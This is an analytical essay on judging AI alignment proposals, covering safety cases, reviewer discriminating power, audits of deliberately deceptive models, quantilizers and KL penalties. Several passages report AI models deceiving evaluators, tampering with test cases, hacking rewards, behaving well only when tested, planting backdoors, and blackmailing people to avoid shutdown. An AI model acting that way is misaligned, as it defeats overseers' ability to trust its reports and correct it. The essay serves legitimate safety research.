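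The same formula works for success. Suppose a crude measure has a 99 percent chance of working if an argument for it is sound and a 30 percent chance if it isn't, and the argument is 80 percent likely to be sound. The estimate is then 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 30, or about 85 percent. Improving the argument so that the 99 percent becomes 100 would raise the estimate only to 86 percent, while checking the argument until it is 90 percent likely to be sound would raise it to 92 percent.

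Ord and colleagues estimate how likely an argument is to be sound by assessing its theory, model and calculations separately. For a simple proxy, the theory might include the claim that a trained system maximizes its objective. The model might be the one with limited resources and a lower bound on each feature, and the calculations are those the estimator makes with that model. If the theory has a 90 percent chance of being adequate, the model 90 percent given the theory, and the calculations 98 percent, the whole argument has a 79 percent chance of being sound.

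Simple mistakes are common enough to matter even when people are careful. Hospitals have strong reasons to get doses right, yet about 1 to 2 percent of doses are wrong. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

A second argument helps if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Suppose two independent arguments each support the 99 percent figure and each is 80 percent likely to be sound. The chance that both are unsound is 4 percent, so the estimate rises from 85 to 96 percent. Two arguments that rely on the same test results aren't independent, because an error in those results could make both unsound.

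### Safety cases and expert judgment

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long had to justify claims that something is safe enough. They write safety cases, which are structured arguments that connect a safety claim to the evidence for it. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, notes that leading AI developers now include safety cases in their safety policies.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through one fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. In this fragment, the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days depends on seven separate judgments. Multiplying the confidence levels gives the overall confidence if the judgments are independent. A more cautious method is to add up the doubts and subtract the total from 100 percent, which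 gives a lower bound however the judgments are related. If each judgment has 90 percent confidence, multiplying gives 48 percent and the cautious method gives 30 percent. To reach 95 percent overall, both methods require about 99.3 percent confidence in each judgment.

Very few judgments about AI deserve that much confidence, and a safety case contains many more than seven of them. Ord and colleagues recommend using several different arguments for the same claim, and Barrett and colleagues suggest this might help. They also conclude that writing down the doubts can improve a safety case even when the final number isn't credible.

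An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case supports this. DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, because that would require both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an understanding of its own situation, and the model lacked at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found little evidence, beyond an analogy with human employees, that severe harm requires such stealth. It also found counterexamples in which nobody had to hide anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. If severe harm doesn't require stealth, a model's poor score on stealth tests isn't much reassurance, however accurate the tests are.

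Some targets have no support. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety case with a target of 1 in 10,000, and its list of open doubts includes that nobody has derived the figure or assessed how confident to be in it. If such an argument had only a 1 percent chance of being unsound, and the risk in that case were 10 percent, the total risk would be about 11 in 10,000.

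Most inputs to these methods are expert judgments. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have only imprecise and disputed probabilities, and have to use them when they can't avoid a choice. How they select the experts therefore matters a great deal. Carlsmith, for example, notes that the people he talks to most about AI risk tend to be people who worry about it.

In the Delphi method, experts typically give separate estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise. Barrett and colleagues tried a version with language models in place of the experts. Using models makes the procedure easy to repeat, but it doesn't make the answers accurate. Models that learned from much of the same text may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

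### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose a city wants an AI to run its bus network for five years. The AI is about as capable as the current planners, and its objective is to maximize passengers' average approval rating in a survey. The plan succeeds if the service is no worse for residents than today. The objective's obvious weakness is that people who stop taking the bus don't answer the survey, so the AI can raise the rating by cutting the routes with the unhappiest passengers. Ratings are cheap to collect and the planners' job is well understood, so the proposal does well on Hubinger's two competitiveness criteria.

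The AI has completed 300 simulated weeks without a failure. With the same starting figures as in the table of test results, it has an 80 percent chance of pursuing the rating. The city's experts give the rating a 60 percent chance of being good enough at this level of capability. If it isn't, they think inspectors have a 50 percent chance of noticing in time. If the AI pursues something else, the inspectors' chance of noticing in time is only 20 percent, because the clean trials have already ruled out the failures that are easy to see.

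| Route to success | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| The AI pursues the rating, and the rating is good enough | 0.8 × 0.6 | 48% |
| The AI pursues the rating, the rating isn't good enough, and inspectors notice in time | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 16% |
| The AI pursues something else, and inspectors notice in time | 0.2 × 0.2 | 4% |

The total is 68 percent if this argument is sound, which the experts think is 80 percent likely. If it isn't, they use 44 percent, the share of proxies that did not fail in the simulations of traffic, epidemics and other systems. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 68 + 0.2 × 44, or about 63 percent.

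All six inputs are partly guesses, so the city should try other values. The last column below shows the estimate when one input changes and the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Estimate from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI pursues the rating | 60% | 80% | 90% | 54–68% |
| The rating is good enough | 40% | 60% | 80% | 57–70% |
| Inspectors notice a bad rating in time | 10% | 50% | 90% | 53–73% |
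| Inspectors notice another objective in time | 5% | 20% | 40% | 61–66% |
| The argument is sound | 60% | 80% | 90% | 58–66% |
| The plan succeeds if the argument is unsound | 20% | 44% | 60% | 58–66% |

The estimate is 26 percent with every input at its low value and 89 percent with every input at its high value. The same group of experts supplied most of the six inputs, and if they are too optimistic about one, they are probably too optimistic about others. The city should therefore report about 63 percent with the full range, rather than narrow the range on the assumption that six errors in the same direction are unlikely.

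The chance that inspectors notice a bad rating in time moves the estimate most. It has the widest range because the city has no record of how often they do. The survey won't help them, since the rating goes up while the service gets worse. The city could narrow the range by secretly planting faults in its simulated timetables and counting how many the inspectors find. If they found 16 out of 20, the city might raise this input to 80 percent and the estimate to 71 percent, although faults that people invent may be easier to spot than those an AI produces.

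## Can we tell a good proposal from a bad one?

A city can test its bus inspectors by planting faults for them to catch. Testing the people who judge plans for controlling very advanced AI is much harder, because nobody knows yet which plans would work. Their estimates may look precise even if they can't tell good plans from bad ones, so a figure such as 20 percent can describe two quite different situations.

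### Two ways to reach 20 percent

An engineer gives a plan a 50 percent chance of working, then runs a stress test that 20 percent of sound plans and 80 percent of unsound plans fail. The plan fails, so the engineer lowers the estimate to 20 percent. A colleague has another plan and no test for it. About one in five earlier plans of the same general kind worked, and nobody has found any feature that was more common in those than in the rest, so the colleague's estimate is also 20 percent.

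The engineer has evidence against the plan, so the sensible next step is to find out what went wrong in the stress test, then repair the plan or drop it. The colleague has no evidence about this plan specifically, and so has no known fault to repair and no reason to switch to another plan of the same kind. Rereading the plan won't change the estimate, but a good new test could change it a great deal. If 90 percent of sound plans and 10 percent of unsound ones passed the new test, a pass would raise the estimate to 69 percent and a fail would lower it to 3 percent.

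The difference matters most when there are many plans to choose from. The engineer can run the stress test on a hundred of them and keep the ones that pass, while the colleague might as well pick one at random.

### What a judge's approval is worth

Discriminating power is how much more often a test or judge passes good proposals than bad ones. Imagine 100 proposals, of which 5 are good, and judges who pass 90 percent of the good ones. What their approval is worth depends on how many bad ones they also pass:

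| Bad proposals that pass | Good ones passed | Bad ones passed | Share of passed proposals that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4.5 | 80.75 | 5.3% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 19 | 19% |
| 1% | 4.5 | 0.95 | 83% |

Judges can truthfully say that they recognize nine out of ten good proposals and still add almost nothing. If they also pass 85 percent of the bad ones, the share of good proposals among those they pass is barely higher than the 5 percent it was before judging.

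The calculation is simpler with odds. Before judging, the odds that a proposal is good are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. A pass multiplies those odds by the discriminating power. Judges who pass 90 percent of good proposals and 20 percent of bad ones have a discriminating power of 90/20, or 4.5, so the odds become 4.5 to 19, a probability of 19 percent. For judges who pass 90 and 85 percent, the discriminating power is only 1.06.

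Rejecting more bad proposals helps far more than passing more good ones. If the judges who pass 20 percent of bad proposals passed every good one, the share of passed proposals that are good would rise only from 19 to 21 percent. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, made a similar point in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a 2022 proposal to build an AI just good enough to take over alignment research. If AI systems can produce proposals easily, it doesn't matter much that judges reject most of the good ones. Judges who passed only 10 percent of good proposals and 0.1 percent of bad ones would pass about six out of every 1,000 proposals, and 84 percent of those would be good.

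A second opinion can also help a lot. If two judges each have a discriminating power of 4.5 and make their mistakes independently, 52 percent of the proposals that both approve are good. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the figure is 19 percent, the same as with one judge.

### Choosing the most convincing proposal

Funders and developers often rank proposals and pick the best, which relies more on accurate judging than a simple pass mark does. Suppose that how convincing a proposal looks is the sum of its soundness and the persuasiveness of its presentation, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. On average, persuasiveness then accounts for half of the winner's lead over an ordinary proposal. If the standard deviation of persuasiveness is three times that of soundness, it accounts for nine tenths.

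Even so, the winner is on average better than a proposal picked at random, unless the features that make a proposal convincing also make it worse. For example, a plan that skips the difficult cases is easier to follow, and its author can sound more confident.

An AI trained to win approval makes the problem worse because it can search for whatever the reviewers like. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objected to Leike's proposal on these grounds. A human reviewer's approval is also a proxy, so rewarding strategies that look promising to the reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer.

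Another participant in that discussion tried to quantify this. Of all possible texts of a certain length, perhaps 2^200 look like promising alignment proposals to a reviewer, and 2^100 of those are correct. An AI that picked at random from the promising ones would have a 1 in 2^100 chance of picking a correct one, or about 1 in 10^30. Looking for texts that seem even more promising wouldn't help, because the correct ones don't look any different.

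Christiano replied that, by the same count, people would almost never write anything both persuasive and sound. He thinks it is more useful to ask how well one could delegate the work to capable people with no scruples. Wentworth answered that people who write their own proposals can also examine the thinking that led to them, and that an AI could more easily fake reasoning that people could follow.

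Christiano is right that the count doesn't give a probability, for the same reason that the existence of a catastrophic proxy doesn't show how often training produces one. But if good and bad proposals look alike to the reviewer, telling them apart requires evidence from outside the text, such as an experiment or knowledge of how the author works.

### Is checking easier than inventing?

Much of the hope that AI systems can help with alignment depends on people being able to check work they couldn't have done themselves. Leike defends this idea in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of problems has solutions that are easy to verify but hard to find. People can also compare two smartphones without being able to build one, and companies judge their employees' work in much less time than the work takes.

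Machine-checked proofs are the clearest case. A mathematician or an AI may need years to find a proof, but a proof-checking program can go through a fully formal version step by step and reject it if any step doesn't follow. The check doesn't depend on understanding the idea behind the proof or on how persuasively it is written. It therefore has enormous discriminating power on whether the theorem follows from the assumptions, but people still have to decide whether the theorem says what they wanted to know. For example, a proof that an AI never takes any action on a list of harmful actions doesn't rule out harmful actions missing from the list.

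Leike also uses evidence from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A NeurIPS paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree 77 percent of the time on whether to accept it. This is weaker support than it sounds, because committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would still agree 62.5 percent of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that a decision is right, since two committees can make the same mistake.

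Christiano's best argument is that people don't have to find the flaws themselves. It is very hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a reported one, because the reporter can carry out the attack. AI systems could therefore search for flaws while people check the reports. Leike cites an early experiment in which a model's criticisms helped people find 50 percent more flaws than they found alone. If people alone caught 40 percent of bad proposals, similar help might raise that to 60 percent. For judges who pass 90 percent of good proposals, discriminating power would rise from 1.5 to 2.25.

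Leike admits exceptions. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is your signature. Deliberately hidden flaws are harder to find than honest mistakes. A malicious AI could plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If reviewers suspect a program is dangerous, they can't run it to see what happens, so rewriting it from scratch could be easier than checking it.

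Wentworth thinks the encouraging examples are a biased sample. People outsource tasks that are easy to check and build competitions around them, so those are the tasks that come to mind. Mathematics and physics are easier to check because researchers have found robust definitions of the things they study, and alignment researchers have no such definitions for the things they care about most. Another critic made the same point with AES, a standard encryption method. Perhaps only a tenth of the effort behind AES went into designing it, and the rest went into learning which attacks a good method has to withstand, but still nobody can prove that AES is secure.

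Yudkowsky's objection is that he doesn't see how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give them good ones. For example, if a foundation holds an essay contest about its own mistakes and the judges always give the prize to a reassuring entry, an AI trained on their decisions will learn to reassure the foundation.

There is plenty of evidence that experts have trouble telling good proposals from bad ones. Leike writes that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress. When two judges give opposite verdicts on a plan, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree about 40 percent of plans, their average error rate is at least 20 percent.

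Christiano replies that if nobody can recognize a good alignment proposal, the field is in trouble with or without AI, because a person who found the solution couldn't convince anyone else to use it. But the mistakes in people's proposals are mostly honest, so readers can rely partly on the author's good faith. They can't assume good faith from an AI that learned to write proposals by winning approval.

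### Different kinds of research and different kinds of checking

Much of this disagreement disappears once we specify which part of a proposal people have to check. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith separates three kinds of work. In "number go up" research, people check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they check whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis predicts new results. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think about the argument, without experiments or formal proofs to rely on. People have a good record of judging normal science but a much weaker one with conceptual work.

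Alignment research includes all three. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith points out that researchers can change anything inside a model and repeat an experiment quickly, which biologists and neuroscientists would envy. But the overall argument that a new system is safe to deploy has a conceptual part, because nobody wants to test it by letting the system fail. That argument may also have to be right the first time, whereas developers can try again when an experiment to make models more capable fails.

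Carlsmith's plan is to automate the experimental work first, then use it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual work. This seems sensible, but it doesn't remove the difficulty, because at some point people still have to decide that results from questions they can check carry over to questions they can't.

Carlsmith also distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Likewise, a manager who can catch an employee's honest coding errors, but not deliberately hidden ones, may still trust the code because the manager has good reason to trust the employee.

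Judging the process behind an AI system's output means studying how the system behaves on tasks people can check and looking inside it for signs of what it is trying to do. This can compensate when people can't judge the output well, but it brings back the problem of systems that behave well only when they recognize a test.

AI assistance can also improve people's judgment of the output itself, though possibly not enough. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of casual online workers could judge new research in string theory, even if they split the job into small tasks and listened to AIs debate the research. Expert physicists might be in the same position when judging superhuman physics. Carlsmith thinks judging work at the level of top human experts should be substantially easier.

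### Why a safe system is hard to recognize

Crash tests are a good guide to what happens in real car crashes. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, gives four reasons why tests of AI may be a poorer guide to how it behaves in use.

He names the most familiar one after the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean until investigators uncovered a sophisticated doping operation. If developers change a model's training and then see less deception, the model may have become more honest, better at deceiving them, or better at judging when they would catch it. A test that counts only observed deception gives the same result in all three cases.

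An AI might behave well as long as people can shut it down, and no test can quite reproduce a situation in which they can't. Similarly, two of King Lear's daughters flatter him while he has power and turn on him after he divides his kingdom between them.

Karnofsky also compares AI safety research to studying human medicine only on mice, because AI systems in 2022 were rarely capable enough to deceive or manipulate their supervisors. This reason has become much weaker, since researchers now have plenty of misbehaving models to study. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike recalls that OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tampered with test cases.

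The last reason is that AIs far more capable than people would be very unfamiliar to us, so a method that worked on every earlier system might fail on them without anyone noticing.

In December 2022, Christiano debated Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture about whether alignment researchers can learn from feedback despite such problems. Alfour was pessimistic because he thought the central ideas were abstract, and that people were bad at breaking such ideas into testable parts or agreeing about them. He also expected methods to fail when systems moved from the laboratory into the world. For example, a model that can take notes on the internet may store information there, where tools that read only the model's internal weights can't find it.

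Christiano thought that most promising methods provide their own feedback. If a method requires people to understand a model's internals, they can test whether they understand those of today's harmless models. They can also study reward hacking in the laboratory, and he thought there was an over 50 percent chance that they could study deceptive models the same way, if deception turned out to be a problem. He advised choosing methods that have no particular reason to fail just when failure becomes catastrophic.

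Events since then have supported Christiano on whether feedback is possible. Leike describes automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behavior in another and a third judges the result. He calls it very imperfect but the best measure available, and reports that it helped Anthropic almost eliminate one kind of misbehavior, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. The improved scores could be an example of the Armstrong problem, but Anthropic also examined the model's internals to estimate how much its awareness of being tested affected the scores, and the effect seemed fairly small.

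Some evidence also supports Alfour's worry about the move into the real world. For example, OpenAI greatly underestimated one form of reward hacking by GPT-5.4. Leike agrees that the problem is in its easy version now, because people can still read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, he expects alignment work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

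### How well do AI reviewers do?

If people are going to rely on AI systems to find flaws, it matters how well the systems can tell good work from bad. Several recent experiments have measured parts of this ability on scientific papers.

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two older open models review papers with planted errors. The models found 12.1 percent of the errors, or 22.2 percent after a one-sentence instruction to verify the content. They gave high scores even to rejected papers. At the 12.1 percent rate, a paper with one error would get past the reviewer 88 percent of the time. Even with no false alarms, the reviewer's discriminating power would be only about 1.14, not far above that of the judges who pass 85 percent of bad proposals.

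Better models find many more errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. Some systems caught errors that others missed, which is encouraging for using one AI to check another. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. That is worrying because the problem with a crude measure is often something it leaves out.

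Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so these results don't show how well the systems tell sound papers from flawed ones. Combining reviewers raises false alarms too. If ten reviewers each wrongly object to 10 percent of sound papers, independently of one another, about 65 percent of sound papers will get at least one objection.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured how many errors AI reviewers catch and how often they flag errors that aren't there. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, then gave twelve AI reviewers both the altered papers and clean copies. For most systems, the false-positive rate was below 10 percent. The choice of model mattered most, so we learn very little from hearing that an AI reviewed a paper unless we know which AI. With the same prompt, three leading models differed by about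 50 percentage points in the share of errors they detected.

A reviewer that objected to 70 percent of bad proposals and 10 percent of good ones would have a discriminating power of 3, because it would pass good proposals at three times the rate of bad ones. That is useful, but if only 5 percent of all proposals were good, only 14 percent of those it passed would be good.

Predicting whether an untried idea will work is harder than finding an error in a written proposal. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), models read two research ideas and predicted which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing. A system built for this task was right 63.6 percent of the time in one test. If it is equally accurate whichever idea is better, its prediction multiplies the odds that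 the chosen idea is the better one by about 1.75.

Where researchers can measure success, they don't have to judge ideas by how they look. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to improve scores on several benchmarks without knowing that the researchers had held back another. For all ten kinds, the method that ranked highest on the agents' benchmarks also improved on the untrained model's score on the hidden one.

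The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven kinds of misbehavior that the humans had proposed ideas for. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. They also warn that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scores, which biases it upward. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would typically be more than 2.5 standard errors better than average. Retesting the top method on a hidden benchmark removes most of this bias.

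These results are good evidence that AI can help with well-defined alignment failures. They don't bear much on the dispute between Christiano and Wentworth, because other researchers had already built benchmarks for those failures. Leike reports little progress on getting models to do hard tasks without a clear measure of success.

### How to test the judges

One way to measure how well we can tell good from bad is a blind audit of models with planted flaws. One team trains some models to have a hidden defect, such as a secret goal, and trains others normally. A second team examines all of them without knowing which are which. Developers should be able to make the defective models easily, since Leike says it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that is just as capable. Karnofsky recommended deliberately training deceptive models for study in 2022.

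The audit has to include sound models, because otherwise auditors could catch every defect by calling every model defective. It also has to be large. If auditors pass 18 of 20 sound models and 2 of 20 defective ones, their discriminating power appears to be 9. But passing 2 of 20 is compatible with a true pass rate for defective models anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent. Even if the 90 percent pass rate for sound models is exact, the discriminating power could be as low as 3 or higher than 70.

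The same approach works for human reviewers. Leike suggests making some of a model's answers better or worse, then measuring how often people notice, with and without AI help. This would show whether the help improves people's judgment or only their confidence.

A second method is to test judges on old proposals whose outcomes are known. The judges must not know the outcomes, which is hard to ensure when the cases are famous or the judges are AI models that have read about them. Alharbi avoided this problem by using conference papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. The old cases must also include both successes and failures. There are no known successes among plans to control superintelligent AI, so nobody can measure how often judges would approve a good one. Researchers can measure this only on easier problems and hope that the judges' skill carries over.

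Judges can also record predictions before the results come in. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) compares five leading models' estimates of how 288 ideas would score with the measured scores. People who assess alignment proposals could likewise record which methods they expect to still work on the next generation of models, for example. As a related safeguard, Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method and the reasons for it in writing before training, and didn't let it change the description after seeing the results. Recorded predictions are especially useful when experts disagree, because the results can show who was right on some of the disputed points.

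With all these methods, the test flaws may be easier to find than real ones. In a blind audit, people can plant only the kinds of flaws they can think of. Collections of old cases have a similar bias, because they include only flaws that somebody eventually found.

A test can overstate reviewers' ability if omissions are rarer among its planted flaws than among real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of inserted mistakes but only 20 percent of omissions, and pass 90 percent of sound proposals. If a tenth of the planted flaws are omissions, the reviewers catch 83 percent of the flaws, for a discriminating power of 5.3. If 60 percent of real flaws are omissions, they catch only 48 percent, and their discriminating power is 1.7. With 5 good proposals in 100, only 8 percent of the proposals they pass would be good, not the 22 percent expected from the test.

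Testers can reduce this bias by reporting results separately for each type of flaw, and by paying a rival team to plant flaws that the reviewers are likely to miss. A low score is more informative than a high one, because reviewers who can't find planted flaws probably won't find subtler ones, while those who find every planted one may still miss a flaw that nobody thought to plant.

### What undecidability shows

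There is also a mathematical argument that no perfect judge is possible. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem later extended this to every nontrivial property of what programs compute.

The argument carries over to AI safety. For any program, we could build an AI that runs it harmlessly in the background, then does something terrible if the program ever stops. The AI is safe only if the program runs forever. A checker that correctly classified every possible AI as safe or unsafe could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

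This rules out a checker that is right about every possible system, but it doesn't show that any particular system is impossible to check. A program that prints one word and stops, for example, is easy to classify. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "can't tell". Such a checker could reject every unsafe system, as long as it also rejected some safe ones. It would be an excellent judge of the 100 proposals in the example, because it would pass some of the good ones and none of the bad.

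Wentworth uses the halting problem to show that checking can be harder than inventing, since anyone can write a program that stops, but nobody can check whether every program does. Christiano answers that a customer who wants a program that stops can send back any program that doesn't obviously do so. That works well if the program's author has to supply a formal proof. If a person only reads the program and finds it obvious that it stops, a clever author may still have hidden something.

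Today's models are hard to check mainly because there are far too many possible inputs and situations, and because nobody has a formal definition of "safe" to check them against. Undecidability is a lesser obstacle, since a real computer has limited memory and one could in principle work through everything a program on it could do, given fixed inputs. Developers could build only systems simple enough to verify, but the theorems don't show whether any of those would be capable enough to be worth building.

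## Does optimizing less strongly raise the chance of success?

People who can't reliably tell good objectives from bad ones can still limit how hard an AI pursues the one they choose. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of when this helps. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt. The proxy score puts 60 percent of its weight on true quality and 40 percent on a feature that human raters happened to reward but that is unrelated to quality.

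| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the model's ordinary answers, the proxy correlates strongly with true quality (0.88), but answer C has the highest score and the lowest quality. If the model always gives the highest-scoring answer, average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.40.

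A developer could optimize less strongly by sampling *n* answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. The developer keeps C if it appears at all, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^*n*, and keeps B only if every sample is B, which happens with probability 0.49^*n*. The average quality of the kept answer is therefore 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98^*n* − 0.3 × 0.49^*n*.

| Answers sampled (*n*) | Chance of A | Chance of C | Average quality | Average proxy score |
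|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 2% | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 86% | 8% | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 82% | 18% | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 19 | 68% | 32% | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 13% | 87% | 0.47 | 0.64 |

Reducing *n* from 100 to 4 raises the chance of getting the best answer from 13 to 86 percent, but reducing it further to 1 lowers the chance to 49 percent. If success only means avoiding C, however, any selection lowers the chance of success, from 98 percent with one sample to 92 percent with four.

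### The Goldilocks theorem

Marklund and colleagues prove that some proxy can do good if it is optimized with the right strength, however little information it contains. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. Their base policy picks at random among the policies that do best on average without any information about the designer's wishes or the surroundings. The AI maximizes λ times the expected proxy score, minus the KL divergence from the base policy. A λ of zero leaves the base policy unchanged, and a larger λ means stronger optimization.

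The theorem holds for any limit above zero on the information a proxy may contain about human preferences. Within that limit, some proxy, paired with some positive λ, beats the base policy on average. The only other condition is that the policies the base policy picks from sometimes differ in how well they do. By contrast, under the same researchers' information bound, a fully capable maximizer of a proxy with too little information leads to catastrophe.

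The proof uses a proxy equal to true utility times a small positive number, plus independent random noise. As the optimization strength λ increases from zero, average true utility initially rises at a rate equal to that small number times the average variance in true utility among the base policy's options. Both are positive, so a small enough amount of optimization must help.

This proxy is convenient because its errors are unrelated to anything people care about. For any other proxy, the same calculation gives the covariance between the proxy and true utility under the base policy. A little optimization therefore helps whenever the two are positively correlated under that policy, as they are in the three-answer example.

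The theorem gives no method for finding a good λ, and the gain it guarantees may be tiny. A developer who can't measure true quality sees only the proxy score in the last column of the table, which rises all the way to *n* = 100. Gao and colleagues could locate the peaks of their curves only because they had a gold model. Without one, a developer has to base the limit on something else, such as how often the base policy causes harm or how closely the proxy tracks human judgments of ordinary outputs.

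### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a design called a quantilizer in 2016. It ranks the actions the base policy might take by their proxy scores, keeps the top fraction *q* of the base policy's probability, and picks at random from what is left. With *q* = 1 it matches the base policy, and as *q* shrinks it approaches a maximizer.

Every action in the top fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely as under the base policy, and all other actions become impossible. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base policy, provided that harm is never negative. With *q* = 0.001, a one-in-a-million risk of disaster becomes at most one in a thousand per choice. This holds however bad the proxy is, and nobody has to know which actions are harmful. Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar guarantee, since it can't make any answer more than *n* times as likely.

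In the three-answer example, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 chooses answer C 4 percent of the time and answer A the other 96 percent. Average quality is 0.88, which is higher than best-of-*n* sampling achieves for any *n*. But with *q* = 0.05, C's share rises to 40 percent and average quality falls to 0.70, which is worse than no optimization. The guarantee limits the damage from a badly chosen *q*, but it doesn't show which *q* to use.

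The guarantee also covers only one choice at a time. A system that makes 1,000 independent choices, each with a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster, has a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster. If a disaster requires two particular actions in a row, the quantilizer can make each action 1,000 times as likely, so the pair can become a million times as likely. Applying the quantilizer once to a whole plan is safer, but a base policy that produces whole plans is harder to build.

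Relying on a quantilizer also requires knowing how risky the base policy is, and ruling out a risk above one in a million takes millions of trials without a failure. If the risk is really one in 500, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 guarantees nothing, because its upper bound on the risk is 1,000 times the base policy's, which is more than 100%.

### KL penalties and heavy tails

Developers usually limit how strongly a language model is optimized by using a KL penalty, which subtracts from the training reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the new model and the base policy. In Gans's example, a penalty weight of 1 raises average quality only slightly, to 0.75. A weight of 0.1 gives 0.82, and the best weight, about 0.035, gives 0.86. A weight of 0.005 is too weak, and average quality drops to 0.55.

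A KL limit gives much weaker protection against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.001 has a KL divergence of about 6.9 nats from its base policy and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most 0.1 percent. Some other policies with the same divergence cause that disaster about 55 percent of the time.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of personal wealth, extreme values are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. The paper models the proxy as true utility plus an error. If the errors under the base policy are heavy-tailed and true utility is not, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy,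 with almost no gain in true utility.

For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than *t* is 1/*t*² under the base policy. A second policy copies the base policy, except that it raises this chance to 10/*t*. The change increases the average proxy score by about 20 in every row of the table. The last column gives chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions.

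| *t* | Frequency under the base policy | Frequency under the new policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.6 nats | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats | 100 |

The policy in the last row behaves normally 99,999 times out of 100,000 and incurs almost no penalty, yet all of its gain comes from error. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy within 0.08 nats of the base policy could raise the average error by only about 0.4.

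"Catastrophic" in the title means that optimization leaves the system no better than its base policy. That outcome fails a high standard for success but might meet a low one. It would be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense only if the rare outputs were very harmful.

The same paper shows that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit. Gans's example shows why independence matters. Its errors can't be heavy-tailed because its scores are bounded, but they aren't independent of true utility, since the proxy overrates the worst answer most. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors probably aren't independent of true utility either.

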